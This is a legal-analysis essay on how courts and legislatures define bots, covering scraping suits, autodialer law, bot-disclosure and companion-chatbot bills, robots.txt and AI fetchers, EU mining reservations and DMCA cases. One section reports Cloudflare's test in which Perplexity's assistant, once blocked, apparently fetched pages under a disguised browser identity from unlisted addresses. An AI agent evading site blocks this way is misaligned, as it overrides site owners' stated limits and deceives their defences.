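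The contract claim then depended on the meaning of "use", because Meta's terms govern "your use" of its products. Meta argued that anyone who visits Facebook uses its physical equipment by sending a request to its servers, but Chen did not accept that this made a logged-off scraper a user, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*. Bright Data had therefore not broken the terms by scraping while logged off, even when it had accounts. Chen also found no breach after the accounts closed, despite what the law firm Quinn Emanuel describes as a purported ban on scraping in perpetuity in Facebook's terms. Meta could still amend its complaint and pursue a separate claim for interference with contracts.

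Chen did not need to decide what "automated means" covers, because the case depended on whether the scraping took place behind a login, as *hiQ* had. Meta could try to rewrite its terms to bind every visitor, but Chen noted that someone can visit Facebook without ever reading them, and a contract requires agreement. Bright Data, however, knew the terms well and had rejected them in writing. Judge Leval, who compared Verio to a man who eats apples from a roadside stand without paying, might have answered that Bright Data couldn't keep taking the data while rejecting the terms.

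X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, also sued Bright Data over scraping, and Judge William Alsup dismissed its complaint in May 2024, mainly because of copyright preemption. Federal copyright law determines who can stop others from copying a work and for how long, and it overrides state-law contract claims that would give a company much the same power over works it doesn't own. X's users own what they post. Proskauer, which defended Bright Data, quotes Alsup's warning that X "would entrench its own private copyright system".

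Preemption is a bigger problem for site owners than Chen's reading of "use", because they can't fix it by drafting better terms. It has limits, though, since a cap of one request every three seconds doesn't resemble copyright the way a ban on copying and selling posts does. Alsup's decision also doesn't bind other judges, and two years earlier Chen had been willing to enforce LinkedIn's ban on scraping.

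### Volume, purpose and the site owners' case

A rule based on whether a site restricts access protects many people whom a definition of bots would cover. Journalists and academics who test websites for discrimination filed briefs in *Van Buren* because their work can break a site's terms, for example when a tester uses an invented name. Readers also do not have to prove that they are human, because the rule allows screen readers, search crawlers and price scrapers to read public pages.

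Site owners have a fair complaint that the gate test does not measure volume. LinkedIn said it blocked about 95 million automated attempts to scrape its data every day. It argued that if it had to admit scrapers, it would have to either leave its servers open to attack or put its pages behind passwords, where the public could no longer see them. Berzon replied that Chen's order still let LinkedIn defend itself against harmful attacks. She was more worried that companies holding data they don't own would decide who could collect it, and so create "information monopolies".

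Meta's practices lend some support to LinkedIn's prediction. People who read Facebook or Instagram without logging in soon reach a screen telling them to log in or open an account. If only a login counts as a gate, site owners have a reason to require logins in more places, which shuts out search crawlers and casual readers along with scrapers.

The test also ignores purpose. A search engine helps people find a LinkedIn member, while hiQ's Keeper product could alert her employer that she might be about to leave. More than 50 million members had at some point used a setting that stops LinkedIn from notifying their contacts when they edit their profiles. LinkedIn argued that many of them didn't want an employer to learn that they were job hunting. Berzon doubted this, since people may just want to spare their contacts the notices, and an employer can always look at a public profile. She also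 pointed out that LinkedIn itself sold recruiters a tool that alerted them to profile changes, although the tool excluded members who had chosen the setting.

Her answer is convincing against LinkedIn, which was planning a rival product, so its concern for its members' privacy was not disinterested. It is less convincing against the members' own privacy concerns. A program that records every change to a profile and calculates who is likely to quit reveals much more than a manager learns by glancing at the profile once a year, but both have the same access.

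Berzon listed other claims owners might bring, including copyright infringement, breach of privacy and, at least where scraping causes demonstrable harm, trespass to chattels. So a site owner who accepts a thousand requests a day from a scraper but not a million has to get the scraper's operator to agree to a limit, or prove that the million requests harmed the site's servers, as eBay tried to do in 2000.

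## Autodialers and bot accounts, 2015 to 2025

Courts could decide the scraping cases without defining a bot, because the CFAA never mentions one. But the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which Congress passed in 1991 to regulate telemarketing, defines an autodialer and restricts the calls people make with it. In 2018, California passed a similar law for online accounts, which defines a bot. Judges spent years arguing over the TCPA's definition, while California's has hardly come up in court.

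### The machine of 1991

Telemarketers used devices that generated phone numbers, either at random or in sequence (555-0001, 555-0002 and so on), and dialed them. Congress found these devices uniquely harmful, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). The devices could tie up emergency lines and, because a company's phone numbers often run in sequence, every line in an office at once. They also reached cell phones, whose owners usually paid for incoming calls at the time.

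The TCPA defines an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, by its "capacity" to do two things. The equipment must be able to "store or produce" the numbers it will call, "using a random or sequential number generator", and it must be able to dial them.

The law defines an autodialer by what it can do, and bans certain uses of it. Nobody may use one to call a cell phone, a hospital patient's room or an emergency line without the recipient's consent. Courts have generally treated a text message as a call. A recipient can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or willfully, so 10,000 unwanted texts could cost a company $5 million. Because so much money was at stake, lawyers argued over nearly every word of the definition.

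### Every smartphone

By 2015 many companies were calling people from customer lists instead of generating numbers to dial. Some argued that their equipment wasn't an autodialer because, as currently set up, it could not generate numbers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that interprets and enforces the TCPA, rejected this argument in a 2015 ruling. It read "capacity" to include a device's "potential functionalities", meaning what the device could do after a change such as new software. Otherwise, a caller could escape the law by removing a feature and putting it back later. The potential had to be more than theoretical, so an old rotary-dial phone was not an autodialer.

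A smartphone was a harder case, because its owner can turn it into an autodialer by downloading an app. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, challenged the ruling along with other businesses. In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set aside the FCC's reading of "capacity". The court reasoned that this reading made every smartphone an autodialer, whether or not its owner had ever installed such an app. Under that reading, a woman who got twenty people's numbers from a friend and texted them a party invitation could owe them $10,000.

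The judges rejected the FCC's reading of the law because it made most American adults potential violators. The FCC had pointed out that nobody was suing consumers over ordinary phone use, but this only meant that people had chosen not to enforce the law as the FCC read it.

They also mentioned a way to keep a broad reading of "capacity" without this result. The TCPA prohibits making a call "using" an autodialer, and a court could take that to mean using the autodialing function. The woman with the party invitations would then not violate the law even if her phone counted as an autodialer. This reading would have made the rule depend much more on conduct, but the court did not adopt it because the challengers had not argued for it.

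The decision struck down the FCC's interpretation without replacing it, and the appeals courts then disagreed about whether an autodialer had to generate numbers. Three held that it did, one of them in an opinion by Amy Coney Barrett, then an appeals court judge. Three others, including the Ninth Circuit, held that equipment could qualify if it stored numbers and dialed them automatically.

### A login alert to the wrong man

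In 2014 Noah Duguid began to receive texts from Facebook warning him that someone had tried to log in to his account from an unknown browser. He had no Facebook account and had never given the company his number. Facebook said the number may once have belonged to a Facebook user. He couldn't get the messages to stop, so he sued under the TCPA. Facebook's system sent the alerts automatically to numbers in its database, but it did not generate any numbers.

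The case depended on whether "using a random or sequential number generator" applied only to "produce" or also to "store". Justice Sonia Sotomayor held that it applied to both. She compared the clause to a rule that students must not "complete or check" homework using homework-help websites, which nobody would read as a ban on completing homework. The comma before "using" also suggested that the phrase applied to both verbs. Facebook's system did not use such a generator, so it was not an autodialer.

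Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but found the grammatical argument weaker than Sotomayor did. He wrote that the homework rule is clear only because everyone knows that teachers want students to do their homework. A ban on hunting "rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet" has a similar structure, yet everyone understands that the neck length applies only to giraffes.

Alito's point is a good one, and it makes the decision depend more on Sotomayor's argument about consequences. If storing and dialing numbers were enough, she wrote, "virtually all modern cell phones" would be autodialers, and their owners could be liable for speed dialing or for an automatic reply to a text. Duguid answered that a phone needs a person to operate it. Sotomayor replied that every device needs some human intervention, even if only to set it up, and she refused to make courts decide "how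 much automation is too much". A definition based on automation would require courts to decide that, and the Court could decline only because Congress had named a particular technique.

Justice Sotomayor's argument about phones in *Duguid* has a gap, because a smartphone with the right app can also generate random numbers. Her reading excludes ordinary phones only if "capacity" means what a device can do now, and the opinion did not settle that. The 2018 ruling against the FCC is still needed to keep smartphones out of the autodialer definition.

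Duguid also warned that number generators were becoming obsolete and that a narrow reading would let a "torrent of robocalls" through. Sotomayor thought he exaggerated, since the TCPA separately restricts calls with artificial or recorded voices, and wrote that his quarrel was with Congress. Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* also describes the technology the definition requires as obsolescent.

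The same definition of an autodialer was far too wide in 2015, as the FCC read it, and has been too narrow since 2021. It doesn't cover a system that texts 100,000 people from a purchased list without human involvement, although those people may be as annoyed as if the system had made up their numbers. The drafters described how autodialers worked in 1991, and callers have since found other ways to reach people in bulk.

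### What plaintiffs did next

To explain how a machine could "store" numbers with a number generator, Sotomayor suggested in a footnote in *Duguid* that it might use the generator to choose the order in which to call numbers from an existing list. Plaintiffs' lawyers relied on this to argue that any dialer that shuffles a customer list is an autodialer. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, rejected the argument for a texting system called Txt Live. The law firm Troutman reports that the court considered the system exactly the kind of equipment that the Supreme Court had excluded.

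The Ninth Circuit also requires an autodialer to generate the phone numbers themselves. Judge Lawrence VanDyke followed that precedent in 2022 but objected to it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Ninth Circuit panel follows circuit precedent on TCPA autodialer definition* (2022), he argued that the precedent leaves "store" with no meaning of its own, although the Supreme Court had used the footnote to give it one. VanDyke has the better reading of the footnote. But under his reading, a company's liability could depend on whether its software shuffled the list or called in alphabetical order, which makes no difference to the people who receive the calls.

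Most plaintiffs no longer rely on the autodialer definition. Steptoe's *Seventh Circuit Issues First in the Nation Appellate Court Decision* (2026) says that the overwhelming majority now sue over recorded messages or over marketing to people covered by the TCPA's do-not-call rules. TCPAWorld's *NOT AN AUTODIALER* (2026) reports that autodialer suits were near an all-time low in 2026, while TCPA suits as a whole were rising.

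That article describes a woman who asked a basement repair company, Woods, for a quote and then received dozens of calls and texts, some after she had told the company to stop. She described a click and a pause before a live agent came on the line, a common sign of a dialing machine. In August 2026 a federal court in Missouri dismissed her autodialer claim because she had given the company her number, so its system had not generated it. The court let her do-not-call claim proceed. That claim depended on her having told the company to stop, regardless of what equipment it used.

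A few autodialer claims still get past the first stage of a lawsuit. In June 2026 a federal court in California allowed a claim based on 105 texts advertising "AI" trading signals to proceed. TCPAWorld's *BAD FACTS BAD LAW* (2026) attributes the ruling to extraordinary facts.

### Artificial voices

The restriction on "an artificial or prerecorded voice" has been much easier to apply to new technology, although Congress defined neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded". In January 2024 New Hampshire voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them to skip the state's primary. A few weeks later the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the restriction covers AI-generated voices. The FCC reasoned that such a voice is artificial "because a person is not speaking" the message.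 A company therefore needs the recipient's consent before making such a call, except in an emergency or where the FCC has created an exemption.

The FCC also refused to exempt technology said to be as good as a live agent. It relied on its 2020 ruling that the restriction covers soundboard calls, in which a live employee chooses recorded clips to play. Because the employee's presence did not exempt the call, the FCC did not have to measure how much of the work a person had done.

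The Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin* (2025), by six votes to three, that federal trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA. A company could now ask a judge to ignore the FCC's 2024 ruling, but according to TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), there is no viable argument that an AI-generated call isn't "artificial". In 2023, the Ninth Circuit had already described an artificial voice as including a humanlike sound that originates from artificial intelligence. A company might plausibly argue that a voice answering in real time isn't "prerecorded", but this wouldn't help, because the TCPA covers calls that use either an artificial or a prerecorded voice.

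The word "artificial" also covers some calls it shouldn't. If someone who cannot speak phoned a friend and had software read her typed words aloud, the TCPA's consent rule would apply to her. The FCC's August 2024 proposed rule, also titled *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), would create an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities.

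The same proposal would require callers to disclose their use of AI, and it defines an "AI-generated call" for this purpose. The definition covers voices and texts that a caller generates with "computational technology or other machine learning" that processes natural language. The FCC asked the public whether the definition was too broad or too narrow, and whether it needed one at all, since the term "artificial" already covered AI voices.

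For voice calls, the answer to the second question is probably no, at least on consent. The disclosure rule would cover only those texts sent with an autodialer, as the TCPA defines one, so after *Duguid* it would miss nearly all texts. A shop could have an AI model write and send a personal message to each of its customers without disclosing anything.

### California's bot account

California passed SB 1001, which took effect in July 2019, in response to fears that bots posing as people were influencing elections and sales. The law counts an automated online account as a bot if "all or substantially all" of its "actions or posts" are "not the result of a person". The definition depends on how much of the account's activity is automated, but the legislature did not specify a percentage.

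A bakery's account might publish 100 posts in a month, 60 of them sent by software on a schedule and 40 typed by the owner on the spot. Sixty percent is not "substantially all" in any ordinary sense, so the account isn't a bot. The share of posts that are not the result of a person may be much lower than 60 percent, because the owner probably wrote the scheduled posts herself, and those surely count as the result of a person.

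If the software also likes 1,000 customer photos a month, it performs 1,060 of the account's 1,100 actions, or about 96 percent. Whether the bakery runs a bot then depends on whether a like counts as much as a post, which the phrase "actions or posts" leaves open.

The threshold is also easy to avoid. Some federal tax rules set "substantially all" at 85 percent. If a court borrowed that figure, someone with 60 fully automatic posts could stay below it by writing 11 more by hand, since 60 out of 71 is 84.5 percent. An outsider usually can't tell which posts were written by hand.

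The word "person" creates another difficulty because the statute defines it to include corporations, partnerships and governments. Under a literal reading, everything a company's software posts is the result of a person, namely the company, so no company's automated account would legally be a bot. A judge would probably reject this reading because the law is aimed partly at commercial accounts, but would then have to give "person" a narrower meaning than the statute does.

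### Two deceptions

An account that meets the definition is still legal in most cases. SB 1001 prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California only if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity, does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and aims to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

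A mattress company would arguably break California's bot law, SB 1001, if it ran a bot account named Emma and let shoppers believe that Emma sleeps on its mattresses. If Emma only gave accurate prices and sizes, SB 1001 wouldn't apply, because the company would be hiding the bot without deceiving anyone about the content. California's false advertising laws usually cover false content already. SB 1001 adds more in elections, where those laws are of little use.

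Free-speech objections explain much of this narrowness. An early version of the bill would have required bots to identify themselves much more generally and made platforms act on users' reports of unlabeled bots. EFF objected that people use bots for poetry, satire and political speech, and that a person wrongly reported as a bot might have to give up her anonymity to prove she was human. The legislature dropped the reporting system and limited the law to deceptive sales and election messages.

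SB 1001 sets no penalty and does not say who should enforce it, so prosecutors must rely on general laws, such as the one against unfair business practices. They have not done so in any well-known case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill to replace the law's main provisions, cites no enforcement in almost six years. The law's definition of a bot may be part of the reason, but under any definition it would be hard to prove intent to deceive people about both the bot's identity and the content of its messages.

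### AB 410 and the question of personhood

Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 in February 2025, when chatbots had become much more convincing. The bill proposed removing existing law's intent requirement and its limits to sales and elections. A bot would have to disclose at the start of an interaction that it was a bot, answer truthfully if asked about its identity, and not mislead anyone about it.

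The bill replaced "person" with "human being" in the definition, which solved the problem with companies. An account would also count as a bot if its posts were "the result of generative artificial intelligence".

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, objected to the addition. It argued that listing posts by generative AI separately from posts that don't come from a person implies that AI posts might otherwise count as a person's. The law would then seem to give AI systems something like personhood.

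The argument has some basis, because courts try to give every phrase in a statute its own meaning. But they also accept that legislatures sometimes repeat themselves to be safe. Sotomayor wrote in *Duguid* that Congress may have taken "a belt and suspenders approach" when it wrote "store or produce". The more natural explanation for the AI wording is that a company might claim that AI output is the result of a human being because a person typed the prompt.

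Two other parts of the bill strengthened the objection. As introduced, AB 410 required the bot itself to disclose and to answer truthfully, as though software could break the law. The committee's amendments moved these duties to the person who uses the bot. The April 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) also changed the "result" of generative AI to its "outputs", so the definition no longer used the same terms for humans and AI systems.

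The wording about AI made the definition wider than it may look. If an employee asks a chatbot to draft all her posts, then edits and publishes them herself, substantially all the posts are arguably outputs of generative AI, so her account could be a bot. The April version protects her elsewhere in the bill, by applying the duties only to someone who uses a bot to "autonomously communicate". The committee said this would exempt bots with some human oversight, but the bill did not define "autonomously". An employee who skims 200 drafts an hour and approves them all would raise the question Sotomayor had declined to answer about phones.

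### Could someone take it for a human?

The April version also limited bots to accounts and applications that "a reasonable person could believe" were human. The committee wanted to exclude cartoon characters in video games and other obviously artificial speakers. Like the TCPA's restriction on artificial voices, this test concerns what the other person experiences, and a court can apply it without counting an account's likes.

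The word "could" makes the test easy to meet. The committee cited a study of 1,000 people, most of whom could not tell human social media posts from a bot's. On that evidence, nearly any fluent account would qualify, and the limit would exclude little beyond the cartoon characters. The results would also change with people's expectations. If people came to assume that every customer-service chat is automated, a reasonable person might no longer believe they were talking to a human, and a company could argue that it no longer had to disclose anything.

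Oakland Privacy preferred to keep the law limited to deceptive uses of bots. One of its members had once run a "surveillance bot" that posted on Twitter whenever a Bay Area city council or county board had surveillance technology on its agenda. The account was openly a bot and did no harm, but a law that covered every bot would regulate it too. EFF went further in a letter of concern, arguing that a general disclosure rule violates the First Amendment.

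The committee thought the constitutional objection had weakened since 2018. A scripted bot delivers only what its author wrote, so restricting the bot restricts the author's speech, but a large language model can write things that nobody chose to say. The committee drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett suggested that as AI makes more of the choices, the link to a human's right to speak may weaken. It also quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who said that a toaster has no First Amendment rights but added that restrictions on AI speech might still violate people's rights.

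This reasoning is persuasive for generative AI, but the bill also covered automated accounts whose posts were "not the result of a human being". It is unclear whether that included a scripted chat account that sends replies written by an employee. If the employee's replies count as the result of a human being, the bill does not cover the account. If they do not, the bill covers the kind of speech that the committee thought the First Amendment protects most strongly.

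The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2. On August 29, 2025, a Senate committee held the bill under submission, which in practice stopped it for the year and left SB 1001's definition in force.

### Three definitions of a companion chatbot

Legislators were already considering other chatbot bills, many of which define a smaller group of products. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), written in February 2026 for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, sorts state and federal proposals by how they define a chatbot. The broadest definitions cover any automated system that simulates conversation, which may include a bank's old menu of scripted answers. Others cover only systems that use AI, or only those that accept open-ended questions and produce answers that nobody wrote in advance.

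For companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, Gluck and Fryc found three main definitions:

- California's SB 243 is capability-based. It covers systems able to simulate a social relationship, however the company markets them, and excludes customer-service bots, video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.
- New York's law is based on behavior. The system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.
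- The GUARD Act, a federal bill, is based on intent. It covers systems that a developer designed or marketed to simulate an interpersonal or emotional relationship.

A man might talk to a general-purpose assistant every night about his divorce. The assistant remembers what he said the night before but never raises a personal subject itself. California's definition probably covers the assistant. New York's does not, because the assistant asks no unprompted questions, and the GUARD Act's does not if the developer built and sold the assistant as a tool for office work. An app sold as an "AI girlfriend" that forgets everything when a conversation ends would fall under the GUARD Act but not under New York's law.

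A developer can avoid New York's definition by switching off the memory or the unprompted questions, much as telemarketers avoided the autodialer definition by no longer generating numbers. The telemarketers' change did not reduce the harm, because a call from a stored list is just as intrusive as a call to a random number. But if memory and emotional questions are what make people dependent on a chatbot, a company that removes them has done much of what the legislature wanted. How well the definition works therefore depends on how much of the harm comes from those features, which is an empirical question.

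An honest company can easily apply the intent-based definition because it knows what it designed. Applying it is harder for others, who may need the company's internal documents. The definition also doesn't cover products that people use as companions when the company didn't intend that use. Advertising is better evidence because it is public, but a company can change it quickly.

California's SB 243 raises the 2015 dispute over "capacity" again, as do bills on AI agents that use the phrase "capable of". A user can often turn an ordinary assistant into a romantic companion by typing one instruction, much as a phone's owner could turn it into an autodialer by installing an app. If the definition includes what a system could do after such a change, SB 243 covers most general-purpose chatbots, except those it lists as exclusions.

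The consequences are milder than under the TCPA. SB 243 lets companies offer companion chatbots but requires safeguards, such as a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. A company that is unsure whether the definition covers its assistant can adopt the safeguards anyway. By contrast, under the FCC's reading of "capacity" in the TCPA, the woman with the party invitations would have needed consent from all twenty guests before texting them.

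## Robots.txt and user-requested visits, 2022 to 2026

Site owners have long had another definition to work with, written by engineers rather than legislators. It belongs to robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers to leave some of their pages alone. Martijn Koster came up with the idea in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to Illyes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines adopted it voluntarily, and it remained an informal convention until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as a proposed standard, RFC 9309.

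The file is plain text at a fixed address on the site. It can be as short as this:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/index.html
```

The top line names the crawler that the rules are for. The next is a request to stay out of the archive, and the last makes an exception for the archive's front page. Both rules match the front page, so the crawler should follow the longer, more specific one. The rules don't apply to any other crawler. A site can address all crawlers by writing an asterisk instead of a name, but a crawler that finds rules under its own name follows those and ignores the general ones.

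*Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, applies to "automatic clients known as crawlers", where a client is any program that requests pages. Its one example of a crawler is a search engine's. It says crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". It advises sites that want to keep visitors out to use something like a password, partly because listing a private page in robots.txt tells everyone where it is.

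For most of the history of robots.txt, hardly anyone needed an exact definition of a crawler. AI companies changed that when they began using programs that fetch a page when a user asks about it.

### Crawlers and fetchers

OpenAI describes three main programs in its documentation for site owners. GPTBot collects pages that may be used to train its models, and OAI-SearchBot finds pages to show in ChatGPT's search results. A site can refuse the first and allow the second. ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question calls for it, and OpenAI writes: "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply." PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that an earlier version of the documentation listed all three programs as following robots.txt.

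Google makes the same distinction more firmly. Its ordinary crawlers "always respect" robots.txt when crawling automatically, but its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the visit. These fetchers include a tool that reads web pages aloud and one that creates link previews in chat messages. In March 2026 Google added Google-Agent, which its AI agents use to navigate websites and perform actions on them.

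Anthropic, by contrast, says that all three of its bots honor robots.txt and won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs. These include Claude-User, which fetches pages for people who ask Claude a question. Anthropic's page on these bots doesn't cover the browsers it hosts, which Claude uses to complete tasks for people. It refers site owners elsewhere for those. Perplexity says its crawler respects robots.txt, though it may still index a blocked page's headline and a short factual summary. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity generally doesn't apply robots.txt to its user fetcher.

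The standard's wording gives OpenAI and Google a decent argument that robots.txt does not cover user-requested visits. A program that fetches one page because somebody asked for it works much like a web browser and is not following links to build an index. If robots.txt bound every automatic client, it would also bind tools that read pages aloud to blind users.

Publishers answer that the effect on them is the same. TollBit (2026), a company that works for publishers, acknowledges that Google-Agent identifies itself better than most AI companies' programs do, but it counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the program's operator calls it. The finances of Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and more than forty other publications, show why. It leaves most of its articles free to read and earns money largely from advertising, licensing and commissions when readers buy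 products through its links. If a fetcher collects a laptop review and the assistant summarizes it, the reader may see no advertisement and click no link.

The volume of requests also complicates the comparison with a browser. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from Perplexity's declared user fetcher, or about 230 to 290 a second. One person's question puts almost no load on a site, but questions from millions of people may produce the kind of load that led Koster to invent robots.txt.

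The weakest part of the companies' position is the phrase "initiated by a user", because someone initiates every program, including the engineer who starts a search crawler. The E-SIGN Act dealt with this by using the test of whether a person reviewed or acted "at the time of the action", and neither OpenAI's page nor Google's has an equivalent. If a user asks an assistant to check two hundred shops every morning for a year, she has initiated every visit, but the traffic would look to the shops much like a price scraper's.

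### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its visits. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues) describes an experiment that followed customer complaints. Cloudflare's engineers bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, put up a robots.txt file barring all bots from every page, and added firewall rules that blocked Perplexity's two declared programs by name. When they then asked Perplexity's assistant about the sites, it described their contents in detail.

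Cloudflare reports that once the firewall stopped the declared program, another program requested the pages. It gave the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and used internet addresses not on Perplexity's published list. The engineers ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched the robots.txt file and stopped because the file disallowed the visit. When they removed that rule and showed it a block page instead, it stopped again. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots.

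According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, Perplexity replied that AI assistants "work fundamentally differently from traditional web crawling". It also said Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers running in the cloud. Cloudflare had put the disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 a day through BrowserBase, which would be at most 1.5 percent of that.

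Cloudflare complained in its post that Perplexity ignored robots.txt and that it disguised its visits. Cloudflare's engineers triggered the visits by asking questions, so whether Perplexity broke the robots.txt standard depends on whether a fetcher is a crawler, which the standard doesn't clearly settle. After the firewall refused the declared program, a program with a false name went in, according to Cloudflare. That is objectionable whether or not a fetcher is a crawler. In its answer about BrowserBase, Perplexity disputes how much of this traffic was its own. This is reasonable to dispute, since Cloudflare attributed the traffic with a private mix of machine learning and network signals and also sells tools for blocking bots. But Perplexity's answer doesn't explain the visits to the test sites.

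Cloudflare cited OpenAI's ChatGPT-User as a good example because it obeyed robots.txt, but OpenAI has since withdrawn its assurance that ChatGPT-User will do so.

### The European reservation

European Union law gives such signals legal force, at least for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Article 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means" for works online. Article 3 gives research organizations a separate permission that owners can't opt out of.

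The directive's preamble counts metadata and a website's terms and conditions among machine-readable means, but it leaves open whether terms written in ordinary prose qualify. A dispute over a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke tested this question. LAION, a German nonprofit, had assembled a dataset of nearly six billion image links with text descriptions, which developers use to train image generators. In 2021 it downloaded the picture from a stock agency's website to check that the description matched. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English prose, prohibited automated programs from downloading or scraping its content.

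In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION because it had copied the picture for scientific research, which no reservation could have prevented. The judges therefore didn't have to decide whether the agency's reservation, written in ordinary language, was machine-readable. They indicated that it probably was, because modern software can understand such language. They noted that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify reservations with "state-of-the-art technologies", and thought it would be odd to let companies build models that understand prose but excuse them from reading a site's terms.

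The appeals court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 but disagreed about the reservation written in prose. It held that LAION could also rely on the general permission in Article 4, because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could recognize and act on such a reservation.

The two courts' rulings can nearly be reconciled, since the appeals court was judging the technology of 2021. On that reading, however, the same sentence on a website might have had no legal effect in 2021 and become valid a few years later, and nobody could say exactly when. A website owner who used robots.txt in 2021 would have had a much better case, because crawlers had been reading that file for decades.

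Robots.txt is a clumsy way to reserve a right in mining because it addresses programs by name, while Article 4 is about what someone does with the copy. An owner who wants to appear in search results but stay out of training data has to list every company's training crawler by name, and the list won't cover new crawlers. The IETF has a working group on signals that state a preference about use and apply to any visitor. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic began to recognize one of these signals, a "no AI training" setting based on a draft from that group. If a site's robots.txt file has a rule naming Anthropic's training crawler, that rule takes priority over the general setting.

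### Requests and barriers in American courts

The United States has no equivalent reservation, so publishers have tried to get a similar result from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's GPTBot circumvented such a measure by ignoring robots.txt files on Ziff Davis websites.

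In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor has to apply some information, process or treatment to get in. A crawler can read the pages simply by ignoring the file, so Stein wrote that robots.txt controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. He added that even if the file did control access, OpenAI would not have circumvented it, because circumvention means actively disabling a measure, such as by decrypting something. Within days he also refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis motion to amend*, 2025). His ruling did not affect the main part of the suit, which alleges that training on the articles infringed copyright.

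Ziff Davis had cited a 2007 decision, *Healthcare Advocates*, in which a court did treat a robots.txt file as an access control. That case involved the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which would not show visitors archived pages that a site's robots.txt file disallowed. The file kept people out because the archive enforced it, and the court warned against applying its finding to robots.txt files generally.

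Stein's reasoning fits the disclaimer in the robots.txt standard that its rules are not a form of authorization. The file might still matter elsewhere as notice. Chief Judge Boudin had told EF that if it wanted to ban scrapers it should say so, and a robots.txt file does that in a form scrapers can read. But after *hiQ*, notice alone probably doesn't make reading a public page a federal offense.

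Site owners have done better with barriers that actually restrict access. SerpApi sells automated access to Google's search results. Google tries to block this traffic with SearchGuard, which runs small tests in the visitor's browser and sometimes shows a CAPTCHA. Google sued SerpApi under the DMCA, and so did Reddit, whose posts appear in Google's results. Reddit also sued Perplexity, which allegedly used SerpApi to collect excerpts of those posts for its answers.

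On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California dismissed all of Google's claims against SerpApi, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). The dismissal was final for the many search results that contain no copyrighted works, because the DMCA protects only copyrighted works. Google had 21 days to revise its claims about results that include copyrighted material, such as licensed images, but it had to allege that the images' owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect them, according to Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed*.

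A federal court in New York then let most of Reddit's DMCA claims go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the difference to the pleadings. Google had alleged only that it held licenses, whereas Reddit described an agreement that restricted how Google could use its content and required Google to protect it from unauthorized access. The court dismissed Reddit's state-law claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment because copyright law preempts them. Reddit's remaining claims are still allegations, but the court held that Perplexity may itself have circumvented SearchGuard by running the queries, and that SerpApi may be liable for supplying the tool. Ticketmaster had made a similar pair of claims about RMG's ticket software in 2007.

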